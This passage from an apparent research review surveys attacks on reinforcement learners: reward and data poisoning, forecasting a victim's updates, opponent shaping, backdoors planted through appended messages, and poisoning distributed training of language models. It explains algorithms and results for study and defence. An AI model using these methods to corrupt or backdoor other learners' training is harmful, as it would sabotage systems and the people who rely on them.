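The same method applies to a DQN in principle, but the state of the attacker's problem then includes the network's parameters and the whole replay buffer. Zhang and colleagues describe only one such test, on CartPole, in which they shrank the state by freezing every layer of the DQN except the last. The frozen layers turn each observation into a fixed set of features, and the last layer computes Q-values as weighted sums of those features. This restricted network is much closer to a Q-table than an ordinary DQN is.

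The DQN had already learned to keep the pole up for the maximum of 200 steps, and it continued to train during the attack. The attacker aimed to make it perform as badly as possible. The experiment compared an attacker trained with TD3 to a naive one that subtracted 1.1 from every reward. Each step in CartPole normally earns +1, so under the naive attack each step earned −0.1, and the learner got a higher total reward by letting the pole fall quickly. The trained attacker ruined the DQN's performance much faster than the naive one.

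This shows that the method can work on a simple neural network, but it provides little evidence of how useful the network's parameters were to the attacker. The naive attack was a weak baseline, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a non-adaptive attacker for comparison. They also did not test whether the attacker could impose a target policy, which is harder than causing poor performance.

In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) attacked deep Q-networks (DQNs) learning the Atari games Pong and Breakout. Their attacker takes over the scheduler, the software that decides when each task on a computer runs. The attacker cannot change a reward's value but can drop it or delay it by a limited number of steps, so the learner credits some actions with rewards that other actions earned. The attacker can also read the learner's current network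 from memory, and uses a separate DQN to choose which reward to release at each step.

The attacker cannot tell which batch the learner will draw from replay, so it calculates how the network would change if it trained on the transitions just released, and uses the result in place of the real update. In attacks with a target policy, the attacker's own learner gets a positive reward whenever the simulated update moves the network's action preferences closer to the target.

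When the attacker wanted only to lower the learner's score, naive ways of delaying rewards also worked very well, so the attacker had little need for a forecast. Making the learner take actions the attacker chose was harder, though Sarkar and colleagues still describe their attacks as highly effective. The attacks remained nearly as effective when the learner rejected rewards that arrived out of order, which limited the attacker to dropping rewards or shifting them later.

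### Whether the attacker has to read the estimates

An attacker may not need to read the parameters of a table-based learner. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the table starts at zero and the updates are deterministic, so an attacker who knows the learner's settings and sees every transition can calculate the whole table. If the attacker did not know the starting values, the error in its copy would fade as the learner overwrote them. An attacker cannot copy a DQN exactly in this way because its initial parameters and batches are random.

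An attacker can also infer which action the learner prefers in a state by watching its behaviour. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the learner takes its preferred action 95 per cent of the time, so a few visits to the state are usually enough. The attacker would not know how far apart the estimates are, but might compensate by making each change larger than necessary if Δ allowed it. The larger changes could cause trouble later, because an inflated estimate in one state spreads to the states that lead to it. No experiment in the paper tests an attacker that relies on behaviour alone.

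When attackers do need the parameters, how hard they are to get depends on the system. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that treats its users' reactions as rewards. A malicious user can easily fake anger at a polite reply, but cannot see the model's parameters and controls only their own conversations. Sarkar and colleagues assume a break-in, and argue that reading another program's memory is often much easier than changing it, because side channels such as the processor's cache can leak its contents.

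Participants in shared training may receive the parameters as a normal part of the process. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers learners that train separately and combine their results through a coordinator, which sends the shared parameters to every member, including malicious ones. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied a similar arrangement for language models, in which several computers generate answers, exchange them and all train on the full set. In one common version, every computer has an identical copy of the model, so an insider always knows the current parameters.

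The attackers in that study made little use of this advantage. In one attack, a quarter of the participants inserted a fixed phrase into otherwise correct answers, so the answers still earned full reward. After as few as 40 rounds, the honest participants' models produced the phrase in almost every answer. An insider who can place data directly in everyone's training set may gain little from tailoring it to the current parameters.

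*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling panels that redirect radio signals, still assumes an attacker who knows both the environment and the Q-learning algorithm. When the learner's estimated Q-value rises above a threshold, the attacker reverses the sign of the reward or shrinks it. The paper also describes this condition as a high average of recent rewards, which an attacker could check without seeing any parameters.

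In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) trained adaptive attackers that see the history of states, actions and true rewards but not the victim's parameters. Some of the victims were transformers that learn in context: they choose actions by reading a record of their past experience while their parameters stay fixed. The record is the only part of such a learner that changes, so an attacker who sees the history knows almost everything that changes from one step to the next.

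In the main comparison, the victim spent 500 steps choosing among five options with different average rewards, and the attacker could corrupt 40 per cent of the rewards. The researchers measured regret, the reward the victim lost by not always choosing the best option. Thompson sampling, a standard method for such problems, had an average regret of 94 under a non-adaptive attacker and 104 under an adaptive one, a difference well within the margin of error. A transformer trained against non-adaptive attackers had a regret of only 23 against another attacker of that kind, but 88 against an adaptive one. Watching the victim therefore gave the attacker no clear advantage against an ordinary learner, which non-adaptive attacks already misled, but a large one against a learner trained to resist those attacks.

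An attacker can watch the victim's transitions to learn about the environment as well as to respond to the victim. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024), the attacker knows which states can follow each action, but not their probabilities or the learner's algorithm. It keeps a table of the values it wants the victim to learn, and uses each new transition to adjust both the table and the false rewards and next states that would produce it. In a maze, a Q-learner took the attacker's route instead of the shortest one, and its estimates converged to the attacker's table. But the experiment supplied a transition for every action in every state at each round, avoiding the problem of unvisited states that made fixed rules so slow on the chain.

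The attacker in Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, also estimates values from outside, by training a deep Q-network on the victim's recorded episodes. The attacker uses this network to find steps where the victim did well. In the records of those steps, the attacker adds a trigger to the observation and replaces the successful action with the one the trigger is meant to cause. The victim then learns to expect good results from that action whenever the trigger appears. In several environments, the attack succeeded every time while keeping rewards within their normal range. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's parameters, but does need much more control over the data, because the attack requires rewriting whole episodes before the victim trains on them.

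In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) return to the question of which tasks an attacker can poison. They study linear tasks, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a set of features, and they measure an attack by the total change it makes to the rewards instead of the time it takes. They prove that an attacker can impose a policy with a total change that grows more slowly than the number of episodes if, and only if, some set of altered rewards makes the target actions strictly best while leaving the rewards for those actions unchanged. The attacker then alters rewards only when the learner deviates from the target actions, which happens less and less often with any learner that steadily reduces its share of mistakes.

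They present Δ₃ as a special case of their test. Δ₃ cannot be the exact limit for every non-adaptive attack on a table, because Huang and Zhu's attack works below it. But the test predicted outcomes well on approximate versions of three simulated control tasks. Attacks succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of the cases it classed as vulnerable and failed in 88 to 95 per cent of those it classed as robust.

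The proof assumes that the attacker knows the environment, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe an attack that doesn't require this knowledge. The attacker first steers the learner towards the target policy while estimating how actions affect later states, then switches to a fixed penalty for actions that deviate from that policy. Neither stage requires the learner's parameters. The attacker relies on predicting where training will settle, which is possible because the attack targets a type of learner that reliably finds the best policy for the rewards it receives.

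## Forecasting how a policy-gradient learner will change

Policy-gradient learners such as PPO discard each batch of experience after training on it, and they have no target network or long-lived replay buffer. An attacker who knows the current policy, the batch and the learning algorithm can compute the next policy almost exactly, because the order in which the learner processes the batch is almost the only source of randomness. With a DQN, the attacker would also have to guess which stored transitions the learner will sample next.

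Much of the research on using such forecasts is about games between learners, where a player can influence another's training only through its own moves.

### Steering an opponent's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA for short, in which a player takes account of how its opponent is about to learn. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' parameters, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected long-run rewards, which depend on both sets of parameters. An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the opponent were never going to change. A LOLA player instead tries to increase

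V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇θ₂ V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the step that a naive opponent with step size η will take next. That step depends on θ₁, so the player can alter it by changing its own behaviour. Earlier methods predicted the opponent's step only so that the player could respond to it.

For small steps, the LOLA player's own update is approximately

Δθ₁ = δ ∇θ₁V₁ + δη (∇θ₂V₁)ᵀ ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂,

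where δ is its step size. The first term is the naive update. The second multiplies the effect of the opponent's parameters on this player's reward by the effect of this player's parameters on the opponent's next step.

Suppose one player can offer another a bonus x for each unit of cooperation y. The offer lowers the first player's payoff by x²/2 and the cooperation raises it by 2y, so V₁ = 2y − x²/2 and V₂ = xy. A naive player treats y as fixed, so it lowers x to zero. If the opponent's step size is 0.5, its next step will raise y by 0.5x. A LOLA player accounts for this step and settles on x = 1, which lowers its payoff by 0.5 but brings half a unit of extra cooperation, worth 1.

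The step size η is an assumption, and *COLA* (2022) points out that the opponent's real step size may differ. If it were 0.1 in the example, the same offer would bring in only 0.2 and the player would lose 0.3.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is close to constant mutual defection, while two LOLA players averaged −1.06. The LOLA pair played tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move) in 81.0 per cent of cases, compared with 20.8 per cent for the naive pair. Both pairs used exact gradients. When the LOLA pair had to estimate gradients from sampled games, it averaged −1.17.

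A LOLA player scored −1.28 against a naive learner, which scored −1.54. In the same experiment, two naive learners playing each other scored −1.99 each. Both players therefore did better when one of them used LOLA, so steering an opponent's learning is not always an attack.

The forecast was much less useful when the player could not read the opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues showed this with the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player earns a point for any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin was their colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA players that could read each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, while those that estimated the parameters from observed actions did so about 60 per cent. If ignoring colour gives 50 per cent, players that had to estimate the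 parameters kept only a third of the improvement.

### Comparing the clean and poisoned next policies

Sun and colleagues apply the same kind of forecast to an attacker who can alter the learner's data. They write the update as

πₖ₊₁ = f(πₖ, Oₖ),

where πₖ is the policy at iteration k, Oₖ contains the states, actions and rewards that the policy has just collected, and f is the learning algorithm. The attacker intercepts Oₖ after the learner has acted but before it updates. The attacker knows f and has seen all the data so far, but does not know how the environment works and cannot experiment in it.

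In the VA2C-P (Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison) attack, the attacker can alter the data in at most C of the K iterations, and each alteration can be no larger than ε. For rewards, ε limits the root-mean-square change. For discrete actions, Sun and colleagues say that ε = 0.1 lets the attacker change 10 per cent of the recorded actions, but their printed formula would allow only 1 per cent in a batch of 100.

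To make forecasts, the attacker keeps an imitating policy as a stand-in for the learner. A white-box attacker copies the learner's parameters into it at every iteration, while a black-box attacker trains it on the same data as the learner. At each iteration, the attacker does the following:

1. The attacker intercepts the batch and uses the true rewards to improve an estimate of how valuable each state is.
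2. The attacker computes the clean next policy, which the learner would reach from the unaltered batch.
3. The attacker searches for an alteration within the limit ε that would make the next policy as bad as possible, or as close as possible to a target policy.
4. The attacker computes this poisoned next policy and measures how much it differs from the clean one.
5. If the difference is large compared with those in earlier iterations, the attacker sends the altered batch. Otherwise the learner gets the original.

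The threshold in step 5 depends on how much of the budget remains. If the attacker can still alter 200 of the remaining 600 iterations, it acts when the difference is in the top third of those measured so far.

This rule for choosing when to attack is based on what Sun and colleagues call the stability radius. For a given update, it is the size of the smallest alteration that can make the next policy differ from the clean one by more than δ in at least one state:

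φ = inf { ε : an alteration of size at most ε gives max d(π′, π̌′) > δ }.

Here π′ is the clean next policy, π̌′ is the poisoned one, d is a distance between their action probabilities, and the maximum is over all states. An update with a small radius is easy to disrupt. Sun and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much alterations below the radius can reduce the policy's expected reward, but the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is about six times the largest advantage of any single action.

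VA2C-P fixes the size of the alteration and ranks the iterations by how much the policy would change, averaged over the states in the batch, without calculating the radius. A large change is not always harmful, although step 3 has already searched for a harmful one.

That search has to judge a policy that nobody has run yet. The attacker does this by reweighting the actions already in the batch, and tries to minimise the average of

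[ π̌′(a|s) / πₖ(a|s) ] × (G − Ṽ(s)),

where G is the discounted reward that actually followed action a, and Ṽ(s) is the attacker's own estimate of the state's value from step 1. Sun and colleagues call the network that produces this estimate the adversarial critic. The learner may have a critic too, but it trains on altered data, while the attacker's critic trains on the truth.

Suppose the current policy took an action with probability 0.5, and the action earned 10 when the critic predicted 7. If the poisoned policy would take it with probability 0.6, the action contributes (0.6 / 0.5) × (10 − 7) = 3.6 to the average. At a probability of 0.4 it contributes 2.4, so the attacker prefers changes that make this successful action less likely.

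Sun and colleagues derive a formula for how each reward affects the next policy under the simplest policy-gradient method. For PPO and other more complicated methods, the attacker changes one reward slightly, simulates the learner's entire update, records the effect, and repeats this for every other reward. The attacker therefore simulates about 200 updates for each adjustment of the rewards in a 200-step episode.

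In VA2C-P, the attacker predicts only the learner's next update. Ideally, the attacker would minimise the learner's reward over all remaining iterations, but the learner has not yet collected the data for those iterations, and the attacker has no model of the environment to generate that data.

### Results of the one-step attack

Sun and colleagues attacked four algorithms: PPO, A2C, the basic policy gradient and ACKTR, a relative of A2C that scales its steps differently. The tasks were CartPole, LunarLander and the simulated robots Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. Each learner made about 1,000 updates, and the researchers averaged ten runs. They compared VA2C-P with two simpler attacks:

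| Attack | Choice of alteration | Choice of iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Arbitrary changes to rewards | Random |
| AC-P | Forecast of the next policy | Random |
| VA2C-P | Forecast of the next policy | Those with the largest forecast change |

When the attacker had access to the learner's parameters, AC-P and VA2C-P both reduced the learner's reward more than random changes did, and VA2C-P did better than AC-P in almost all cases. The black-box version of VA2C-P was weaker but still worked. Random changes often had little effect and sometimes helped the learner. Sun and colleagues plot these results but don't tabulate them, so it is easier to tell which attack did better than by how much.

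The gap between AC-P and VA2C-P shows that forecasting which updates are vulnerable helps. The gap between AC-P and the random attack is harder to interpret, because the random attack made its changes without a goal. An attacker could use the critic to find actions that did better than expected and cut their rewards by a fixed amount, without simulating an update. Sun and colleagues did not test such an attack, so part of AC-P's advantage over the random attack may come from having a sensible goal rather than from simulating updates.

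The experiments with VA2C-P give better evidence that the learned policy changed than the policy induction experiment on Pong did. VA2C-P alters the records after the learner has acted, so the learner always acts on true observations, and any fall in its reward comes from what it has learned. The attack also taught learners to "always go right" in CartPole and LunarLander, whether it altered states, actions or rewards. The adapted policy induction attack mostly failed this test. It chose each alteration for its effect on the learner's next action, while VA2C-P chose alterations for their effect on the next policy.

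An attacker who could alter all three kinds of data did even better by altering, at each iteration, whichever kind would change the policy most.

Sun and colleagues also tried the method on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains on random batches from a replay buffer. They let the attacker alter the sampled batch at every update, and the learner's reward fell significantly. The attacker needed access to that batch to compute the next policy. For attackers without this access, Sun and colleagues suggest altering or inserting records in the buffer, but they did not test this.

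### Looking further ahead by practising

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) replaced the formula for the opponent's next step with a player that learns from experience how opponents change. In their method, *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS), the player meets a freshly initialised opponent, plays while the opponent makes many updates, and then starts again with a new one. Training maximises the player's total reward over the whole sequence, so the player can accept lower reward early if that makes the opponent more exploitable later.

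In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with sequences of 100 updates, the average rewards against a naive learner were:

| Player | Player's reward | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 |

LOLA gained much less than M-FOS, even though it had a perfect model of the naive learner's next step. The learner scored below −2 against M-FOS, although always defecting would have guaranteed it at least −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated reliably, then alternated between defecting and offering cooperation on unequal terms. This works because each gradient step takes the learner only part of the way to its best reply, so it is always adjusting to a policy that M-FOS no longer plays.

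In this game, M-FOS had access to the opponent's current policy. In the Coin Game it observed only the opponent's play, and it earned 44.26 points against a PPO learner that lost 24.62. Two PPO learners playing each other got about 4 points each. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 review of the security of interacting AI agents, includes M-FOS as a case study and stresses that M-FOS needs no white-box access.

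Training against an opponent does not always find the best strategy. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both a genetic algorithm and PPO, and reported the better result for each opponent. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm's strategy scored −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, while PPO's only drew, at about −1.03 each.

Batch size also limits how much a player can influence the learner's update. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, note that when a learner averages over B games, a single action changes its update by only about 1/B. Larger batches also make the update easier to forecast, because random variation falls roughly as 1/√B. Going from 100 games to 10,000 cuts the random variation by a factor of 10 but the influence of one action by a factor of 100. An attacker who can alter a fixed number of records therefore loses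 more influence than it gains in predictability, while one who can alter a fixed share keeps its influence and gets a better forecast. Meulemans and colleagues derive a training method that adds up the small effects across all the games in a batch, and it outperformed earlier methods of this kind.

Newer work has also reduced the computation needed for the one-step approach. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses Advantage Alignment, which needs no second derivatives and fits inside PPO. It adds a term to the player's advantage that multiplies how well the player has recently done by how much an action benefits the others. So the player learns to favour actions that help the others after it has done well, and actions that hurt them after it has done badly.

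Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed that a language model can steer another one's training just by playing against it. Both players were copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The victim updated with PPO after every game of 20 rounds. The steering player updated only after five games, and its prompt included a count of all earlier outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection gives each player 1, two ordinary learners got 1.00 each, but the steering player got 3.96 and its victim 0.10. A summary of earlier rounds alone did not have this effect, so the gain seems to come from training across the victim's updates. In a game that rewards coordination, the same method raised both players' average from 1.30 to 3.96. The evidence is limited to one small model and games with two actions.

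A learner may be open to this kind of steering even when its parameters never change. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a model to adapt to its opponent within a single game of 100 rounds, froze it, and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by making cooperation the first agent's best reply while keeping a larger share of the reward for itself. When two such extorters trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

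### Rehearsing whole training runs

In all these games, the attacker is a player whose moves affect the victim's rewards. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) removes almost all of this influence. Its attacker can only append a message to each observation, consisting of a few numbers that a fixed function calculates from the current state. The message does not hide any of the observation, affect the rewards or change what happens next. The attacker cannot see the victim's actions or parameters, and cannot change the function while the victim trains. Real examples might include tags on the content that a recommender system learns from, or stock-market orders placed too far from the current price to be filled.

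The message depends only on the state, which the victim already sees, so it gives the victim no new information. Lu and colleagues prove two propositions about how little such an attacker can do:

- The attacker has no influence at all on a learner that stores its policy or values in a table, provided that the initial entries for a state are the same whatever the message.
- A learner that is guaranteed to find the best policy in any environment will still find it, and will earn the same reward as it would without the messages. The attacker may be able to slow it down.

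The first result holds because the table has a separate row for each combination of state and message. A given state always comes with the same message, so the learner uses only one row per state. A different function from states to messages would make it use different rows, but those rows start with the same entries and receive the same corrections. In a neural network, however, a correction for one observation can also change the outputs for others, and the attacker can influence this through the messages.

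To find harmful messages, Lu and colleagues used evolution strategies, a method that improves a set of parameters by trial and error:

1. The attacker starts with a message function that has parameters φ.
2. The attacker makes many copies of φ and adds different random noise to each.
3. For each copy, the attacker trains a new victim from scratch with PPO, appending that copy's messages throughout.
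4. The attacker scores each copy by the victim's average reward over the whole training run, with lower rewards counting as better.
5. The attacker moves φ towards the copies that scored well and repeats the process.

If F(φ) is the score, n is the random noise and σ is its scale, the direction of the move comes from the identity

∇φ E[F(φ + σn)] = E[(n/σ) F(φ + σn)].

The right-hand side depends only on the final scores, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through the victim's updates or predict any of them. For CartPole, Lu and colleagues trained 8,388,608 victims, which took two hours on four GPUs. Each victim made 32 updates, so preparing to attack one 32-update run took about 268 million updates.

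Lu and colleagues tested the attack on CartPole, on Pendulum and Reacher (two simple control tasks), and on a simplified version of Breakout. Victims that received the learned messages did far worse during training than those that received zeros or the output of an untrained function. When the scoring was reversed, the same procedure produced messages that helped victims learn faster. Each message function was tested on ten new victims, so its effect was not limited to the learners used to train it.

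The harm appears to come from interference between updates. Lu and colleagues divided CartPole victims' experience into ten groups by how far into the episode it occurred, and computed the update each group would produce. Under the harmful messages, updates from early in an episode conflicted with those from late in the episode, so learning from one part undid some of the learning from the other. The updates reinforced each other when the messages were helpful.

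Lu and colleagues also compared their attacker with one that trained alongside a single victim, using a method called robust adversarial reinforcement learning. This second attacker could change its messages as the victim learned, add randomness and train against the victim's current policy. It still did less harm, because the victim eventually learned to ignore the messages. They attribute this to the second attacker not considering how the victim's policy would develop. Their own attacker also had millions of rehearsals, so the result may partly reflect how much practice each attacker got.

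### Making victims easier to predict

An attacker can also use the messages to plant a backdoor. Lu and colleagues trained two message functions together, one for use during the victim's training and one for controlling the finished policy. In Reacher, the victim learns to move a robot arm to a blue circle, and the attacker later tries to make the arm reach for a yellow circle elsewhere. The second function gets one attempt to control a finished victim it was not trained on.

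In CartPole, Pendulum and Reacher, the attacker had nearly as much control through the messages as a PPO agent that operated the cart, pendulum or arm directly. The messages sent during training mattered in Reacher, where even an attacker that could practise on the finished victim did not achieve full control if the victim had trained with messages from an untrained function.

The attacker can control unfamiliar victims because the messages it sends during training make them more responsive to later messages and make them respond alike. Lu and colleagues trained ten Pendulum victims with the learned messages and ten with messages from an untrained function, then varied the message while keeping the state fixed. The first group's actions covered a much wider range as the message changed, and its ten victims responded very similarly.

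This suggests that an attacker can create some of the predictability. There would normally be no reason for ten PPO learners with different starting parameters to respond in the same way to a meaningless input. The evidence comes from one simple task and covers only how victims respond to messages, so their parameters may still have been very different.

### What each kind of forecast costs

| Method | What it forecasts | What the attacker needs beforehand | What the attacker sees during the real run |
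|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | The next update | The update rule and an assumed step size | The opponent's parameters, or its behaviour |
| VA2C-P | The next policy, clean and poisoned | The learning algorithm | Every batch, and the parameters if white-box |
| M-FOS | The effect of play over many updates | Opponents to practise on | The opponent's policy, or its play |
| Adversarial Cheap Talk | The outcome of a whole run | A simulator and copies of the learner | The state of the environment |

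An attacker using VA2C-P does not need a simulator of the environment, but it must intercept every batch throughout training, even those it leaves unaltered, to keep its ranking of iterations up to date. It must also finish hundreds of simulated updates before the learner makes its real one.

The attacker in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* does nearly all the work in advance. Once the message function is ready, it takes almost no compute to run and can target any number of similar victims. The attacker doesn't need to know when training began, whereas one using an attack that changed over time would have to track the victim's progress.

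Rehearsal requires knowledge of the victim's learning setup. Lu and colleagues describe their attacker as having no access to the victim's parameters, but the rehearsals used the same algorithm, network size and settings as the victims in the tests. A real attacker would have to guess these. The experiments do not include victims with a different algorithm or settings, so it is unclear how accurate the guess would need to be.

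Rehearsal also takes longer when the victim trains for longer. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in supervised learning, where an attacker prepares a language model to misbehave only after someone else fine-tunes it. The attacker simulates some steps of that fine-tuning, and the preparation time grows in proportion to their number. Evolution strategies require a complete run for every trial. The settings for simplified Breakout imply about 33,000 rehearsals of 1,024 updates each. If each took 16 hours, as the first stage of Behzadan and Munir's Pong training did, a single machine would need about 60 years to run them all. Faster simulators and parallel computing would shorten this considerably, but the attacker would still need a good copy of the environment.

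No experiment has compared VA2C-P with a rehearsed attack on the same task and with the same data access. The closest comparisons are between M-FOS and LOLA, and between the rehearsed messages and those of the attacker that trained alongside its victim. In both, the attacker that planned further ahead did better, but it had also practised on many more learners, so its advantage could come from the longer forecast, the extra practice, or both.

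## Attacks that need no forecast of individual updates

A reinforcement learner that works properly ends up with a policy that collects a lot of whatever reward it receives. An attacker who replaces the true rewards with false ones can therefore expect training to end with the policy that the false rewards favour, without forecasting individual updates or knowing the learner's parameters, its next batch or when it copies its target network. This is the strongest argument against treating predictable updates as the main weakness of deep reinforcement learning.

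Zhang and colleagues' 2020 non-adaptive attack relied on the same forecast and needed thousands of steps to impose a policy on a five-state chain. Later attacks extend the idea to deep networks, and many alter only a small share of the data.

### False rewards and the policies they produce

Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, study table-based learners that minimise costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They show that Q-learning still converges when an attacker falsifies the costs within a bound, and they work out how the final values and policy depend on the false costs. From this they derive conditions under which the attacker achieves its target policy, and a "robust region" of false costs within which it never can. For temporal-difference learning, which estimates the long-run cost of a fixed policy, the error the attacker causes is at most a constant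 times the size of the falsification.

Those results concern tasks with a finite number of states. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attacked deep reinforcement learning agents. The attacker sees each state, action and reward as it occurs and can change the reward before the agent receives it. It does not know the learning algorithm, the network's parameters or how the environment responds to actions, and it cannot store past data to learn from.

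They call their method an adversarial MDP attack. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task: its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The attacker invents a second task that differs from the real one only in its rewards. At each step it samples a reward r̂ₜ from the false task and adds

Δₜ = r̂ₜ − rₜ

to the true reward rₜ, so the learner receives r̂ₜ. The false reward function stays the same throughout training, which means that the learner faces an ordinary, unchanging task. Xu and colleagues assume that the learner is efficient: with probability at least 1 − p, it finds a nearly optimal policy for any such task and departs from the best actions on no more than a small share δ of steps.

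The limit on departures also limits how many rewards the attacker has to alter. If the false task leaves the rewards for its own best actions unchanged, the attacker only has to alter a reward when the learner does something else. With a fixed set of actions, the expected share of altered steps is at most (1 − p)δ + p, which is about 3 per cent if δ is 2 per cent and p is 1 per cent.

Reversing the sign of every reward turns the worst policy into the best one, but it requires more changes because the attacker has to keep altering rewards even after the learner has adopted that policy. When Xu and colleagues allowed changes on only 1 per cent of steps, sign reversal left a TD3 learner on the Hopper robot with a reward of 3,157, compared with 3,502 without an attack.

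### Penalising arbitrary actions

Xu and colleagues propose two ways to build the false task. Both start from a policy π† that the attacker generates at random.

In the action evasion attack, the attacker subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the learner takes the action that π† would take, so the learner comes to avoid one arbitrary action in each state. In a maze with many walls, that action is likely to be the only way forward at some junction, so the learner never reaches the exit. In an open space, the learner can take a route that avoids the penalized moves and loses little.

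The action inducing attack works better in open spaces. The attacker penalises every action except the one π† would take, and the learner ends up following a random policy. The printed definition has a sign error that would reward the unwanted actions instead. For robots, whose actions can take any value in a range, both attacks treat actions within a set distance of each other as the same.

The penalty must be large enough to outweigh what the penalised actions earn. Suppose the learner's best policy earns 100 per episode and uses a penalised action ten times, while the best policy that avoids penalised actions earns 40. A penalty just above 6 per use then makes the second policy look better. If the first policy used a penalised action only once, the penalty would have to exceed 60.

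The two attacks also differ in how often the attacker must intervene. If a DQN with four actions has adopted the policy the attacker wants but still explores on 10 per cent of steps, it takes the evasion attack's one forbidden action on 2.5 per cent of steps and one of the inducing attack's three forbidden actions on 7.5 per cent.

### Results on DQN, PPO and SAC

Xu and colleagues attacked two variants of DQN on four simple control tasks, and PPO, SAC, TD3 and a related algorithm on four simulated robots. They mostly let the attacker alter between 0.5 and 20 per cent of training steps. They ran each experiment ten times and scored it by the best policy the learner had at any point, so an attack did not count as successful if the learner did well early and collapsed later.

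Most learners, including the DQN variants and PPO, scored much lower under at least one of the attacks. A baseline that changed rewards by a fixed amount at random times usually did little, as expected, because subtracting the same amount from every action's reward leaves the order of the actions unchanged when all episodes have the same length. The attacks failed against one DQN variant on LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suggest that this variant may not have met their assumption about efficient learning. On MountainCar, where a weak car must rock its way up a hill, learners rarely took penalised actions after the first few rounds of training, as expected under the assumption.

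Xu and colleagues plot most of these results but give exact figures for Hopper. The table shows the best reward each learner achieved when the attacker could alter 0.5, 1 or 2 per cent of steps.

| Learner and attack | 0.5% of steps | 1% of steps | 2% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random times | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
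| TD3, random times | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

Action evasion almost destroyed the performance of both learners, SAC and TD3, once the attacker could alter rewards at 2 per cent of steps. Both train on random batches from a replay buffer, so the attacker did not know when the learner would use an altered reward, and evidently did not need to. The inducing attack was less reliable, and results varied widely between runs at some settings.

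The attacker altered rewards rarely, but each change was large: 25, when a very good Hopper policy earns only about 4 per step. Changing 1 per cent of rewards by 25 averages 0.25 per step over the whole of training.

Xu and colleagues also ran one of the few direct comparisons between a forecasting attack and a fixed one. They compared the black-box version of VA2C-P, which simulates the learner's next update, with action evasion. Both attacks targeted a PPO learner controlling Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, for 600 episodes. Without an attack, the learner averaged a reward of 30.07 over training. VA2C-P reduced this to 25.49 and action evasion to 14.75. VA2C-P took 7,049.5 seconds to compute, compared with 135.7 seconds for action evasion.

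These numbers overstate the case for the fixed attack. The comparison covers a single task, and the settings appear to let both attackers alter every batch. VA2C-P gains much of its advantage by choosing the most vulnerable batches, which would not help if it could alter all of them.

In the same test, the reward fell to −2.16 when the attacker built the evasion attack from an expert policy, and so penalised the actions that a good learner would take. This attack requires prior knowledge of the task. But in this test, an attacker who knew which actions were good did far more damage than one who knew how the learner computes its updates.

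### When a false task can succeed

The attacks on Hopper only had to make the learner perform badly, and almost any bad policy would do. Imposing a particular policy is harder, and some tasks do not allow it at a reasonable cost. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact test for linear tasks. In such a task, the reward at stage h of an episode is

rₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θₕ,

where φ(s, a) is a list of d numbers describing the state and action, called features, and θₕ is a list of weights. The transition probabilities are linear in the same features.

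The attacker looks for false weights θ†ₕ that make the target policy π† best by as wide a margin ε as possible. The test computes the largest such margin, ε*, subject to three conditions:

- Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every action a other than the target action, where Q† is the value of an action under the false rewards.
- φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ, so the reward for the target action does not change.
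- ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d, which limits the size of the false weights.

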